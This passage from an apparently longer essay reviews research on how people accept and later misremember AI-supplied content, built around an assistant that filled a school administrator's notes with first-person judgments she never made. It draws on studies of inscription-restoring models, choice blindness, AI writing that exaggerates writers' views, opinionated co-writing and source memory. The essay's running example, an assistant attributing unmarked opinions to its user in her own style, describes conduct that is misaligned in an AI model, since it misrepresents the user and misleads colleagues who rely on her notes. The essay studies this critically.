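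Badian objected that the theory had no support outside such brackets. Scholars restored the title because they accepted the theory, and the restored text then appeared to confirm it. He allowed that "a new inscription may confirm it tomorrow", and showed only that other words would fit the gap, for example that the envoys went "jointly" to Alexander. Hammond replied that it was Badian's own restorations that a historical theory had inspired. Badian answered that his proposals started from difficulties in the text, and that he had offered them only as alternatives.

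The dispute over the embassy is narrow, but the same circular reasoning can easily happen elsewhere. Suppose the assistant marks the small sample as important because school administrators tend to care about evidence. A colleague who believes the same thing about administrators reads the column and takes it as confirmation, even though the entry adds no evidence because the assistant based it on that belief.

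Statistical work on inscriptions can have the same problem. *Ancient Greek votive epigraphy* draws on a dataset that stores each text both with and without editors' restorations, and it uses the restored version to include highly probable restorations. It acknowledges that editors may have added a formula to broken dedications because the formula is common, which would inflate its count. A researcher can at least rerun the analysis on the unrestored texts, but the administrator can't do the same with a finished column that doesn't mark what was added.

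### When a model proposes the missing letters

Ithaca, a model from Google DeepMind and several universities, predicts missing letters in Greek inscriptions. Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* by hiding one to ten letters of surviving text. Ithaca's first suggestion was exactly right 62 percent of the time. Two graduate students who specialized in Greek history and inscriptions got 25 percent right when they could search for similar texts, and 72 percent when they could also see Ithaca's suggestions.

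The model showed the students its twenty best suggestions, ranked by probability. Over the whole test set, that list included the right answer in 78 percent of cases, so the students seem to have recognized it most of the time when it was there. Ithaca can also highlight the parts of the surviving text that most influenced a prediction. Two people are a small sample, and Assael and colleagues caution against reading the result as a contest between historians and machines. The gain still suggests that a ranked list lets experts use knowledge the model lacks, whereas the administrator saw only one entry per row.

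Aeneas, a later model for Latin, also retrieves similar inscriptions that a historian can compare with the damaged one. According to Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025), its top twenty suggestions included the right answer for 73 percent of gaps of up to ten letters, and for 58 percent when it didn't know the gap's length. In a study with 23 historians, those who saw both the similar texts and the model's predictions did best. Colavito, a commentator quoted by Whalen, considers Aeneas a useful starting point for research, but points out that its makers don't call its results definitive or even accurate.

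These models learn partly from editors' guesses. Ithaca's training texts, for example, kept the letters that editors had restored in square brackets. Assael and colleagues deny that this amounts to what Badian called "history from square brackets". They argue that the restorations in the training data are plausible and accepted by experts, and that the model's own restorations are only suggestions. This is a good answer to the charge that Ithaca treats guesses as facts, but the editors' guesses still influence which restorations the model ranks as likely.

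Cullhed and Thörn Cleland (2026) argue in *Stoicheia* that, for the roughly 80 percent of inscriptions Ithaca trained on, its proposals can't be independent of earlier scholars' restorations. They therefore trained ten versions of their own model, Stoicheia, each leaving out a different tenth of the inscriptions and papyri, so that an editor can choose a version that wasn't trained on the text in question.

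Stoicheia is also more accurate. On the same 3,000 test gaps, its first suggestion was right 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for Ithaca and 64 percent for Ithaca's Aeneas-based successor. On six inscriptions that scholars had edited only after all the models' training data was collected, the figures were 64, 48 and 53 percent. The two tests differ in other ways, so the drop may not come entirely from unfamiliar texts.

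Artificial gaps are easier to score than real damage, and the training data can skew which gaps a model restores well. According to *Apollo Restore* (2026), earlier models do best on gaps of up to three letters, because editors routinely fill those and the models learn from their restorations. Experts need the least help with such gaps. Many papyri also lack the regular letter spacing that lets an editor estimate how much is missing, so *Apollo Restore* presents a model that infers the length from context.

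None of these accuracy figures applies to the administrator's seven rows, because she made no entries there that a test could hide. A test could hide one of her three marks instead, but it would cover only points she had considered.

Stoicheia always gives an answer without indicating how likely it is to be right, which Cullhed and Thörn Cleland list as a limitation. They compare it with an older program for marking the length of Greek vowels, which gives no answer in 40 percent of cases because the evidence is inconclusive. They think a model that always answers is more useful only if an editor can tell which answers to trust.

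They also warn that a machine's supplement is dangerous because it is fluent. If an editor adopts one without an independent argument, later scholars may cite it as though it rested on evidence. They are somewhat reassured that classical scholars have worked with conjectures since the third century BC and know the risks. The colleague who prepares a board meeting from the administrator's notes has no such training, and nothing in the column would prompt anyone to ask which entries are conjectures.

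## Why users accept a supplied judgment when they see it

Even on the day she asks, when the administrator knows that the assistant filled in seven of her rows, she may read a wrong entry and leave it uncorrected. Changing the cell takes a second, but she first has to notice that the entry doesn't fit. Experiments since 2005 have found that people often miss such mismatches, even when they involve choices the people made moments earlier.

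### Defending a choice one didn't make

Psychologists first demonstrated choice blindness with a card trick. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed participants the photograph they had not chosen and asked them why they had chosen it.

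Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13 percent) at the time. They noticed at most 27 percent even when they had unlimited time to choose and the two faces looked quite different. The total across all conditions was at most 26 percent, including suspicions that participants mentioned only in an interview afterward.

Explanations given after a swap seemed as emotional, detailed and confident as the others to raters who didn't know which were which. Some mentioned features that only the substituted face had. Others clearly described the original, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled.

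People may not care much which of two strangers they picked, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg tried a similar trick with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated statements about current controversies, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism.

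Some of the statements were on a slip of paper that stuck to the back of the clipboard when the participant turned the page. When the participant turned back, the same ratings appeared beside statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor e-mail now seemed to have agreed that they should. Participants then read aloud and explained three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

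Participants spotted about 41 percent of the reversals immediately. Counting people who said in the debriefing that something had felt wrong, the total was 47 percent. Overall, 69 percent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer, and 53 percent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People noticed reversals more often when their ratings were more extreme, but they still missed 31 percent when the rating was at the very end of the scale. Those who considered their moral opinions strong in general were no better at noticing than anyone else.

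People who noticed a reversal usually assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale, and almost nobody suspected the survey. So a user who senses that an entry in her notes is odd may blame herself rather than the notes.

The administrator has one advantage over these participants, because she knows the assistant wrote part of the table and can read it critically. But they could compare the altered answer with their real one from minutes earlier, and she has no earlier answer of her own about the small sample.

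### Preferences between AI responses

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested choice blindness in the kind of comparison between AI responses that developers use to train models. Fifty people recruited online each made 20 comparisons. After four of these, Wu showed them the response they had rejected, under a heading saying they had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice. They objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9 percent), and 39 of the 50 people never objected.

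One question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose a response about Venus and its association with the devil, but the next page showed one that called Lucifer itself a planet. The participant praised this second response as specific and accurate, citing its claim about how bright Lucifer is in the sky.

Language models, with some manual checking, sorted the justifications by which response each one drew on. Only 21 percent drew on the rejected response, 34.5 percent drew on the one the person had originally chosen, and 35.5 percent were too vague to assign to either, such as "Good response. I like it." People who described their original choice hadn't adopted the rejected response, and some may have written from memory without reading the page closely. Nine people never objected during the task but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterward.

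So the experiment is better evidence that people leave a false attribution uncorrected than that they come to believe it. In a set of notes, though, both have the same result, because an entry the administrator doubts but leaves in place looks the same as one she believes.

The 9 percent figure probably doesn't apply to notes that people care about. Wu's participants judged unfamiliar text, and their preferences seem to have been weak, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time. They also couldn't see the two responses side by side when they wrote their justifications. If the assistant reversed the administrator's own "yes" for the bus costs, she would very likely notice. The seven open rows are more like Wu's task, because she may have no strong view about them and the column shows her only one answer.

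Wu also told 15 language models, without pressuring them, that they had chosen a response they had rejected. Nine of them accepted this at most 1.5 percent of the time when their earlier answer and its reasons were still in the conversation. When only the choice was left, one of the nine, DeepSeek-R1, accepted the false claim 51.7 percent of the time, up from 1.5 percent, although six models still rejected it almost every time. Written reasons may also help people notice when a judgment attributed to them isn't theirs, but the administrator has reasons on record for only three rows.

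### Asking writers to correct the text

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked people to check a text they knew an AI had written, which none of the experiments above did. They gave 1,501 adults in the UK three political propositions each. For each proposition, these writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.

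Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then received only the rating, only the bullet points or only the paragraph, and wrote its own version of the writer's opinion. The researchers asked writers to edit this version until it reflected their opinion. Writers then chose which paragraph they would rather use to explain their view to someone. A model that received only a rating had to come up with every reason, much as the assistant did in the administrator's table.

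Writers edited 23 percent of the AI paragraphs, and most edits were minor. The rate stayed below 30 percent for every kind of input, including the bare rating. Writers preferred the AI paragraph in 63 percent of cases and their own in 16 percent, and had no preference in the rest. Since they had already written their own paragraph, they weren't choosing the AI version just to save effort.

About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. Röttger and colleagues define distortion as the difference between how readers perceive a writer when they read the AI-assisted paragraph, including any edits, and when they read the writer's own paragraph. They left out cases where the writer preferred their own paragraph. On scales from 0 to 100, AI assistance made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, and their paragraphs 23.4 points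 more informative.

Distortion was greatest when the model had the least to go on. These figures average the size of the change over 20 scales, ignoring its direction:

| What the model received | Average distortion |
|---|---|
| Rating only | 10.5 points |
| Bullet points | 10.2 points |
| Full paragraph, to improve | 6.0 points |
| Full paragraph, to rewrite | 4.8 points |

The bullet points helped surprisingly little, even though they contained the writer's main reasons. A list of reasons may not show how strongly the writer holds them. The administrator's brief notes have the same problem, since an assistant couldn't tell from "expect the same here" how tentative to sound about the sample.

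With AI assistance, writers whose own paragraphs ranked near the bottom for confidence seemed 18.3 points more confident, while those near the top seemed only 2.6 points more confident. If the administrator had only a faint doubt about the sample, "I found the small sample important" would overstate that doubt in the same way.

Models don't always make opinions more extreme. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. The share of essays that took no side was 69 percent higher among people who relied heavily on a language model than among those who wrote without one. This result may differ from Röttger and colleagues' because they gave the models a position to work from, while an essay question doesn't contain one. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* also gives examples of models changing an essay's claims when asked only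 to correct its grammar.

The changes also affect how readers treat the writer. In a follow-up by Röttger and colleagues, readers could give part of 20 pence to a paragraph's writer, believing that the amount would triple and that the writer could return some of it. They gave 1.56 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. The difference was 2.49 pence for paragraphs with high distortion and 0.58 pence for those with low distortion. In another follow-up, highly distorted paragraphs shifted readers' opinions 2.87 points more than the writers' own paragraphs did, while those with little distortion had no detectable advantage.

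Distortion was greater where the original writing was weaker, so part of this advantage may come from better writing. Even so, a colleague could find the assistant's complete sentences more persuasive than the administrator's own short notes.

### Warnings, instructions and reranking

Writers did object to some of these changes when asked about them in general. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average tolerance was 81 for AI making their writing clearer but only 35 for AI making their political views seem more extreme. They might have accepted the paragraphs because they didn't know AI could have this effect.

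Röttger and colleagues tested whether warnings change how writers treat an AI paragraph, using 669 new writers. Some saw a pop-up warning that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme and less open to change, that it tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, or both. The warning appeared before they edited the AI paragraph and again before they chose between the two versions. None of the warnings had a reliable effect on how often writers edited the paragraph or preferred it. Writers who saw no warning edited 23 percent of the AI paragraphs and preferred 58 percent of them.

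The researchers conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. That seems right for ignorance of the general tendency, but the warnings didn't show writers what had changed in their paragraph. A writer can believe that AI often exaggerates and still think this paragraph is fine. Similarly, the administrator could see a notice that AI-generated entries may not reflect her views and still accept the entry she is reading.

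Instructing the model didn't work either. In a study with 769 more writers, the researchers added 113 words to the prompt, explaining that AI makes opinions seem more extreme and telling the model to preserve the writer's position. Extremity rose by 6.2 points with the instruction and 7.4 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Reranking* worked better. The model wrote ten versions of each paragraph, and a program picked one using two predictions trained on readers' earlier ratings. One prediction, *P*, was the political position readers would see in a version, where 50 is neutral. The other, *B*, was the position they would see in the writer's own paragraph, estimated from the bullet points. The program calculated

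excess extremity = |*P* − 50| − |*B* − 50|

The program multiplied positive excesses by 0.688 and the size of negative excesses by 0.448, then picked the version with the lowest penalty. The weights match the shares of writers who objected to seeming more extreme and more moderate, respectively. If *B* is 70, a version at 80 has an excess of 10 and a penalty of 6.9, while a version at 58 has an excess of −12 and a penalty of 5.4. The program would choose the more moderate version, although it is slightly further from the writer's position.

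Reranking the AI paragraphs to favor less extreme ones reduced the increase in extremity from 7.4 to 3.4 points, but also reduced the share of writers who preferred the AI paragraph from 59 to 49 percent. The selected paragraphs raised writers' confidence, clarity and apparent knowledge less. Readers tend to see confident, clear writers as more extreme, so selecting against extremity also removed some of what writers liked.

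The formula also measures only how strong a position is, so a paragraph that argued just as strongly for the other side would get a perfect score of 0. A model working from the writer's bullet points would rarely produce such a paragraph. Reranking requires an estimate of what the writer would have said, which can be based on the bullet points but not on the administrator's seven empty rows.

Developers have little incentive to make an assistant describe its users more accurately if the users then like it less. Röttger and colleagues suspect that the distortions come from training models to produce text that people prefer. If a developer counted every entry the administrator left unchanged as a success, her acceptance of supplied judgments could reinforce the assistant's tendency to add them.

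Standard tests might not reveal such a problem in the training data. Wu trained reward models, which predict the response people prefer, on data with some preferences reversed. Reversing 10 percent lowered a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

### Acceptance or recognition

A more favorable explanation is that the AI's text may express people's opinions better than their own writing does. When writers chose the AI paragraph over their own, 52 percent of the time they said it reflected their opinion better. Those choices made up about a third of all cases in the main study. Many people find it hard to put an opinion into words but can recognize a good statement of it, as when a friend says "so what really bothers you is the cost" and is right. The administrator may have felt uneasy about a trial at one school without being able to say why. If so, the assistant's reason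 could be a better account of her reaction than anything she would have written.

One result counts against this as a general explanation. Röttger and colleagues asked writers about themselves, including how confident they were, and asked readers some of the same questions about the writers. Readers' impressions were less accurate when they read AI-assisted paragraphs. If those paragraphs expressed the writers' views better, readers' impressions should have been more accurate. Still, a paragraph could exaggerate someone's confidence and get their reasons right, so this doesn't show that the writers were mistaken about the reasons.

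A better test would vary what the assistant attributes to people. Researchers could give the same table to many administrators and decide at random whether the entry for the small sample is "yes" or "no", with a plausible reason for either. Someone who recognizes her own judgment should accept one version and reject the other. The two acceptance rates should then add up to no more than 100 percent. If they add up to more, some people would have accepted whichever version they saw:

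share who would accept either version ≥ acceptance of "yes" + acceptance of "no" − 1

If 90 percent of users accept "yes" and 70 percent accept "no", at least 60 percent would have accepted both. If instead only 10 percent accept "no", the results are consistent with recognition. Röttger and colleagues showed writers only one AI paragraph per proposition, so their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

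In the moral survey, participants accepted about 53 percent of the reversed answers. They would presumably have accepted nearly all of their own original answers too, which suggests, as a rough estimate, that they would have accepted either version of about half the answers. The share could be higher for the administrator's open rows, where she may have no earlier judgment to recognize.

### When a suggestion changes the opinion

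The administrator might also agree with an entry because reading it changed her mind. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) studied this effect by asking 1,506 people in the US to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote without help. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

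People who received suggestions were about twice as likely to argue for the position the suggestions supported as people who wrote without help. On a later survey question, 45 percent of those whose suggestions favored social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had no help. The average shifts in survey answers were small, at 0.22 standard deviations toward "good" and 0.19 toward "bad".

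Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5 percent entirely from the model, so they weren't just accepting whatever appeared. Yet even when the model's suggestions opposed their own view, only 30 percent noticed that the suggestions were one-sided, and about 20 percent thought the model had influenced their argument.

The researchers deliberately made the model one-sided and asked for opinions in the same session, so the study doesn't show how long the change lasts or how large it would be with an ordinary assistant. One explanation they discuss is that people without a firm opinion infer one from what they have just written. If that is right, the administrator would be most open to influence on points she hadn't yet considered.

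*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines how such influence happens. The researchers interviewed 19 people who had just written with a similar one-sided assistant, showing them replays of their sessions, and analyzed logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before writers had worked out their own ideas. Writers then spent much of their effort deciding whether they agreed with the suggestion and building on it, instead of thinking of something to say.

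The interviewees felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. But when a suggestion raised a topic, that topic was more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text the writer had accepted directly. A writer can delete the assistant's words and still take up the topic they raised. The administrator could delete the entry about the small sample and still bring up sample size at the board meeting.

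## How supplied content is later remembered as one's own

Suppose the administrator keeps all seven entries and reopens the table six months later, when the board returns to the question of start times. She reads "I found the small sample important" and tries to remember whether she did. This takes *source memory*, the memory of where an idea or text came from, as distinct from memory of the item itself. According to *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*, source memory is harder than item memory, and poor attention during the original experience damages it more. If she only skimmed the entries when she first saw them, she may later recognize the sentence but not remember who wrote it.

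### How people infer where a memory came from

Memories don't usually include a record of where they came from. According to the *source monitoring framework*, which the psychologist Marcia Johnson and her colleagues set out in 1993, people infer the origin from what a memory contains. *Source Monitoring*, by Johnson and Mitchell, mentions features such as the people and place involved, colors, emotions and thoughts at the time. A memory with a lot of sensory detail probably comes from something that happened. Memories of one's own thoughts usually have less of that detail and more traces of mental effort, as *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring* also explains.

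People make most of these inferences quickly and without noticing. Sometimes they check more carefully, especially if a mistake would have serious consequences. In an example from Johnson and Mitchell, someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town that day.

When a memory has few useful features, people rely on how familiar the item feels and on what would make sense. In an example from *Source memory for advertisements*, they may decide that they read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it sounds left-wing. *Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?* reports that people also guess according to how often each source came up. The administrator's guess would then depend on which notes she counts. If she remembers that the assistant filled in most of this column, she may attribute even her own note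 about the buses to it. If she thinks of her notes in general, nearly all of which she wrote herself, she will probably guess that she wrote the sentence about the sample too.

People can also mistake an inference for something they experienced. In a 1973 experiment that Johnson and Mitchell describe, people who heard that a man had dropped a delicate glass pitcher often remembered hearing that he broke it. If the administrator remembers the article and knows that she tends to be careful with evidence, she could similarly misremember having doubted the sample, because such a doubt would fit both.

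### Why finished notes offer so few clues

In a paper notebook, the administrator could recognize a colleague's handwriting, but in her table the assistant's entries are in the same font and column as her own and imitate her style. Remembering that she worked on the table that afternoon doesn't help her tell them apart either, because that memory fits both her own entries and the assistant's.

Fluency can mislead people about whether they wrote something. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people took the ease of processing something as a sign that they had produced it themselves. A sentence in a user's own notes would probably feel familiar to her if it reads smoothly and concerns an article she remembers, even if she didn't write it.

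Rereading the sentence for signs of AI probably won't settle the matter. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of studies on telling AI-generated content from human work, concludes that people generally aren't reliably better than chance at it, and that they do worse with text than with images or voices. Those studies mostly concern other people's writing, and the administrator knows her own habits better than a stranger does. But her three notes are only a few words each, which leaves little style to compare.

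Her best remaining clue would be a memory of thinking the judgment through. When she marked the bus costs, she thought about her district's contract, and she may remember doing so. She has no such memory for the sample if she only glanced at the entry. But if she stopped to consider whether one school can tell us much, months later she could take her memory of that thinking as evidence that the judgment began with her. Checking entries carefully should help her catch those that don't fit, but it may also make the ones she keeps feel more like her own.

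### Borrowed ideas in group brainstorming

Psychologists have found something similar in experiments on *cryptomnesia*, or unintentional plagiarism. In 1989, Alan Brown and Dana Murphy had groups of people take turns coming up with ideas, then asked each person to recall only their own and to think of new ones. People presented someone else's idea as theirs in 3 to 9 percent of cases, according to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018). *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), a review of two decades of this research, describes source monitoring as the most plausible explanation.

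How often people later claim someone else's idea as their own depends on what they do with it in the meantime. Stark, Perfect and Newstead, in *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, had participants imagine some of the group's ideas, suggest improvements to others and hear others again. Perfect and Stark, summarizing such work in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, report that people later claim ideas they have improved far more often than ideas they have imagined or reheard. A common explanation is that improving an idea resembles having one, so people confuse the two when they try to remember. Perfect and Stark tested whether the cause might instead be that improved ideas become more personally relevant, and concluded that it wasn't.

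In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" at finding words in puzzles. When they later tried to recall the words they had found, they claimed the computer's words substantially more often than Brown and Murphy's participants had claimed each other's ideas. This shows that people can unintentionally take credit for a machine's contribution, even when they knew at the time which turns were theirs. Because the two studies used different tasks, the comparison doesn't show that people borrow more from machines than from other people.

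### One week after working with a chatbot

Zindulka and colleagues tested how well people remembered the source of ideas and text after working with a language model. They gave each of 184 adults eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and asked for five ideas per problem, each in one to three keywords. Participants then wrote one sentence about each of their 40 ideas. For half of the ideas and half of the sentences, they had to paste in text from a chatbot, GPT-4.1 mini, and could only delete parts of it. For the other half, they had no chatbot and the software blocked pasting.

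About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they also said whether the idea and, separately, the wording had been their own or had come with AI support. Fewer than 10 percent had guessed that the second session would test their memory of the first.

Participants were usually right about the sentences, but much less reliable about the ideas:

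| Idea from | Sentence from | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When the chatbot supplied the idea and the participant wrote the sentence, participants claimed the idea as their own 62.3 percent of the time. If they had guessed at random between the two answers, they would have been wrong only half the time.

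Zindulka and colleagues describe the drop from 92.4 to 37.7 percent as 95 percent lower odds of a correct answer. This is easy to misread as a 95 percent lower chance. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

odds without AI = 0.924 ÷ 0.076 ≈ 12.2

odds with an AI idea = 0.377 ÷ 0.623 ≈ 0.61

The second figure is about 5 percent of the first, so the odds are 95 percent lower. The chance of being right fell less, by 54.7 percentage points, or 59 percent of its original value. If that chance had fallen by 95 percent, participants would have been right less than 5 percent of the time.

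### Remembering, guessing and reading the clues

A correct answer may come from memory or from a lucky guess. Zindulka and colleagues separated the two with a statistical model in which a person who recognizes an item either remembers its source, with probability *s*, or guesses. If *g* is the probability that a guess is right, then

chance of a correct answer = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *g*

For ideas, Zindulka and colleagues estimated *s*, the probability of remembering the source, at 0.39. When people had forgotten the source, they guessed "my own" 57 percent of the time. A person would therefore correctly attribute 74 percent of their own ideas (0.39 + 0.61 × 0.57) and 65 percent of the AI's. For sentences, *s* was 0.62, and people who had forgotten the source guessed "AI" 60 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that people guess this way because a bare idea feels like their own thought,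 while a polished sentence feels like something a chatbot would write.

The model uses the same *s* for all ideas, so it can't explain why people did so much better on an AI idea when the AI had also written the sentence. The published percentages suggest that people relied on who wrote the sentence almost as much as on who had the idea. At the test, participants saw the sentence but not the original keywords. When they had written the sentence, they claimed the idea as their own in 92.4 percent of cases if it was theirs and 62.3 percent if it was the AI's. When the AI had written the sentence, the figures were 64.0 and 20.7 percent. On average, having had the idea raised the rate of claiming it by about 37 percentage points, and having written the sentence raised it by about 35.

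That strategy would be sensible in ordinary life, where the person who writes a sentence has usually thought of its content. It also fits what participants reported, since 58 percent mentioned writing style as a clue. But the assistant wrote the entries in the administrator's table to sound like her, so the same strategy would lead her to claim them as her own.

Her table most resembles the last row of Zindulka and colleagues' results, because the assistant supplied both the judgments and the wording. If the rates from that experiment applied to her, she would later claim one or two of the seven judgments as her own. If she had kept the assistant's judgments but rewritten the explanations in her own words, she would be closer to the second row and might claim four or five. A conscientious user might do this rewriting to make the notes feel less artificial. These numbers are only illustrations,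 because the experiment had no first-person judgments and the AI's sentences weren't written to imitate anyone.

Participants also overestimated their own accuracy, on average putting it at 1.12 times the true figure for ideas and 1.06 times for sentences. For ideas, their estimates were not reliably related to their actual accuracy. When only the idea or only the sentence had come from the AI, people were about equally confident in right and wrong answers about the idea, at around 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. The administrator's certainty that she came up with the point about the sample may therefore be weak evidence that she did.

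The participants had no chat history to consult, but the administrator might have one. Zindulka and colleagues also didn't test summarizing, though they expect it could blur the sources further because a summary stays close to an existing text.

### A word slipped into a list

The closest experiment to altered notes is older and did not involve AI. In 2019, Risko, Kelly and colleagues, in *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation*, asked students to listen to about 20 unrelated words and type them into a computer file. The researchers then turned off the screen for 30 seconds while the students counted backward by sevens. When the students got their file back, they wrote down the words they had heard and rated their confidence in each. They did this with four lists, and while they were counting on the fourth, a researcher secretly typed an extra word into the file.

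All 72 students in the first experiment and all 40 in the second wrote down the extra word. The second experiment added a surprise test without the file to check whether students remembered the word or had only copied it. Students saw words one at a time and said whether each had been on the final list. They said yes to the inserted word 60 percent of the time, to real words from that list 66 percent and to new words 2.5 percent.

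The third experiment, with 120 students, replaced the copying with a yes-or-no judgment about each word while the file was still open. About 78 percent said that the inserted word had been on the list, compared with 98 percent for real words. The later test without the file gave a somewhat weaker result than before:

| Type of word | Said yes, experiment 2 | Said yes, experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
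| On the final list | 66% | 70% |
| Inserted into the final list | 60% | 45–50% |
| On the list before it | 40% | 35% |
| On the first list | 16% | 18% |
| New | 2.5% | 4% |

(The range in experiment 3 covers words inserted in the middle and at the start of the list.)

The comparison with new words makes the effect look larger than it probably is. By the final test, the students had already seen the inserted word in their file and copied or judged it, so it was bound to seem familiar. Words from the previous list were familiar too, and students wrongly placed 35 to 40 percent of those on the final list. They placed the inserted word there more often in both experiments, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Each student saw only one inserted word, so the 60 percent in the second experiment is 24 of 40 people, with a 95 percent confidence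 interval from 43 to 73 percent.

Familiarity may therefore explain much of the result. The result is just as relevant to the administrator, because familiarity with an entry she read in her own notes could mislead her.

### Partial doubt

The students did not trust their files completely. In the second experiment, their average confidence in the inserted word was 50 percent, compared with 85 percent for the real words. In the first experiment, 19 of the 72 students wrote down the inserted word with 0 percent confidence. They may have thought they had to copy everything in the file, or that the word must have been on the list even though they didn't remember it. In the third experiment, students who accepted a word inserted in the middle of the list took about half a second longer to do so than others took to accept a real word in that position.

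These doubts rarely led anyone to suspect the file. In the second experiment, 80 percent of students showed no knowledge of the change when asked whether anything about the final list had stood out. Even after learning that the researchers might have added a word, only 28 percent could pick it out, compared with about 5 percent expected from guessing.

The students who doubted the word while looking at the file were less likely to remember it later as real. In the third experiment, 54 percent of those who accepted it with the file open also accepted it afterward, compared with 26 percent of those who rejected it. This is only a correlation, and students with better memories for the list may simply have done better on both tests. But if doubt does protect later memory, the administrator's best chance to avoid the error is when she first reads the entries. Even then, the choice blindness experiments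 found that people often miss a judgment that isn't theirs.

The zero-confidence answers also suggest that the administrator could make a mistake without having a false memory. She may trust the column and tell the board that she had concerns about the sample. If someone then showed her the chat log, she would probably correct herself easily. She might find it harder to give up the judgment if she had come to remember making it.

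### What happens when people know their notes can change

The administrator knows that the assistant wrote in her table, so she has a reason for caution that the students Risko and colleagues tested did not. In *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation* (2021), Pereira, Kelly and colleagues tested how much such knowledge helps.

Their first experiment followed a similar procedure with 32 students, but after the fourth list the researchers revealed the word they had added to the file. Only 19 percent of the students said they had noticed. The students then did a fifth list, and the researchers inserted another word. On the fourth list, 94 percent of students accepted the inserted word, compared with 72 percent on the fifth. For comparison, the researchers used a word originally in the same part of the list, which every student accepted both times.

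In the second experiment, held online, 160 people could consult their saved list while typing the words they thought they had seen. Among those told about the first insertion, the share who typed the inserted word fell from 78 to 41 percent. Among those not told, it went from 65 to 58 percent. The notice did not reliably reduce how often people typed the real word used for comparison, so it seems to have made them better at spotting the inserted word rather than more suspicious of every word.

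The notice in Pereira and colleagues' study was more effective than the pop-up warnings that Röttger and colleagues gave writers about AI's general tendency to exaggerate. This may be because it identified a specific word that people had just failed to catch, while the list was still fresh enough in their memory to compare with the file. The two studies differ in too many ways to be sure, though. Even with the specific notice, two in five people accepted the next inserted word.

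In the third experiment, also with 160 people, half were told before the last list that they wouldn't have their saved copy at the test. They got it anyway, with a word added. Of these, 44 percent typed the inserted word, compared with 66 percent of those who had expected to have the list. People who don't expect to rely on their notes probably put more effort into remembering, which later helps them notice a change. The surprise of getting the list back may also have made them suspicious.

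This is discouraging for the administrator, because someone who asks an assistant to finish her notes presumably plans to rely on them, so she has less reason to memorize the article or her reactions to it. Pereira and colleagues also tested people only while the list was in view, so their results don't show whether a notice reduces false memories later, such as after six months.

### From ideas and words to judgments

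None of these experiments tested whether people later remember a supplied judgment of importance as their own, and no published study seems to have done so. The existing work covers different parts of the administrator's situation. Risko and colleagues secretly changed people's own notes and tested their memory within minutes. Participants in Zindulka and colleagues' experiment knew when they were using the chatbot and pasted its text themselves, but still misattributed many of its ideas a week later. So the mistake doesn't require secrecy, although secrecy probably makes it more common.

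The administrator's delay is longer than the delay in either experiment. Risko and colleagues expect people to be more vulnerable when days or months pass between writing something down and consulting it. *Eliciting cryptomnesia* found that the length of the delay affected how often people claimed their partner's words as their own.

It's harder to say how it matters that her entries are judgments. People have almost no way to work out whether a word belongs in a list of unrelated words, but the administrator can ask herself whether doubting a small sample sounds like her. That would help her reject an entry that conflicts with her views, such as a "no" for the cost of buses. But it would also lead her to accept any entry she finds reasonable now, even if she didn't think of it when she read the article. If she looks at the sample again and finds it worryingly small, she may conclude that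 she must have thought so all along.

A judgment is also more personal than a suggestion for reducing plastic waste, and people may remember their own reactions better than ideas they produced for an experiment. The administrator would probably remember, even without her notes, that her district's last attempt failed because of parents' working hours. But for the seven open rows, she may have had no reaction to remember.

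*Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, an opinion piece by a researcher who usually revises a manuscript about 20 times, suggests that after many rounds of alternating edits with AI, an author may be unable to tell which wording was originally theirs and may gradually come to feel "I wrote this." The essay compares this to hearing a childhood story so often that you seem to remember the event.

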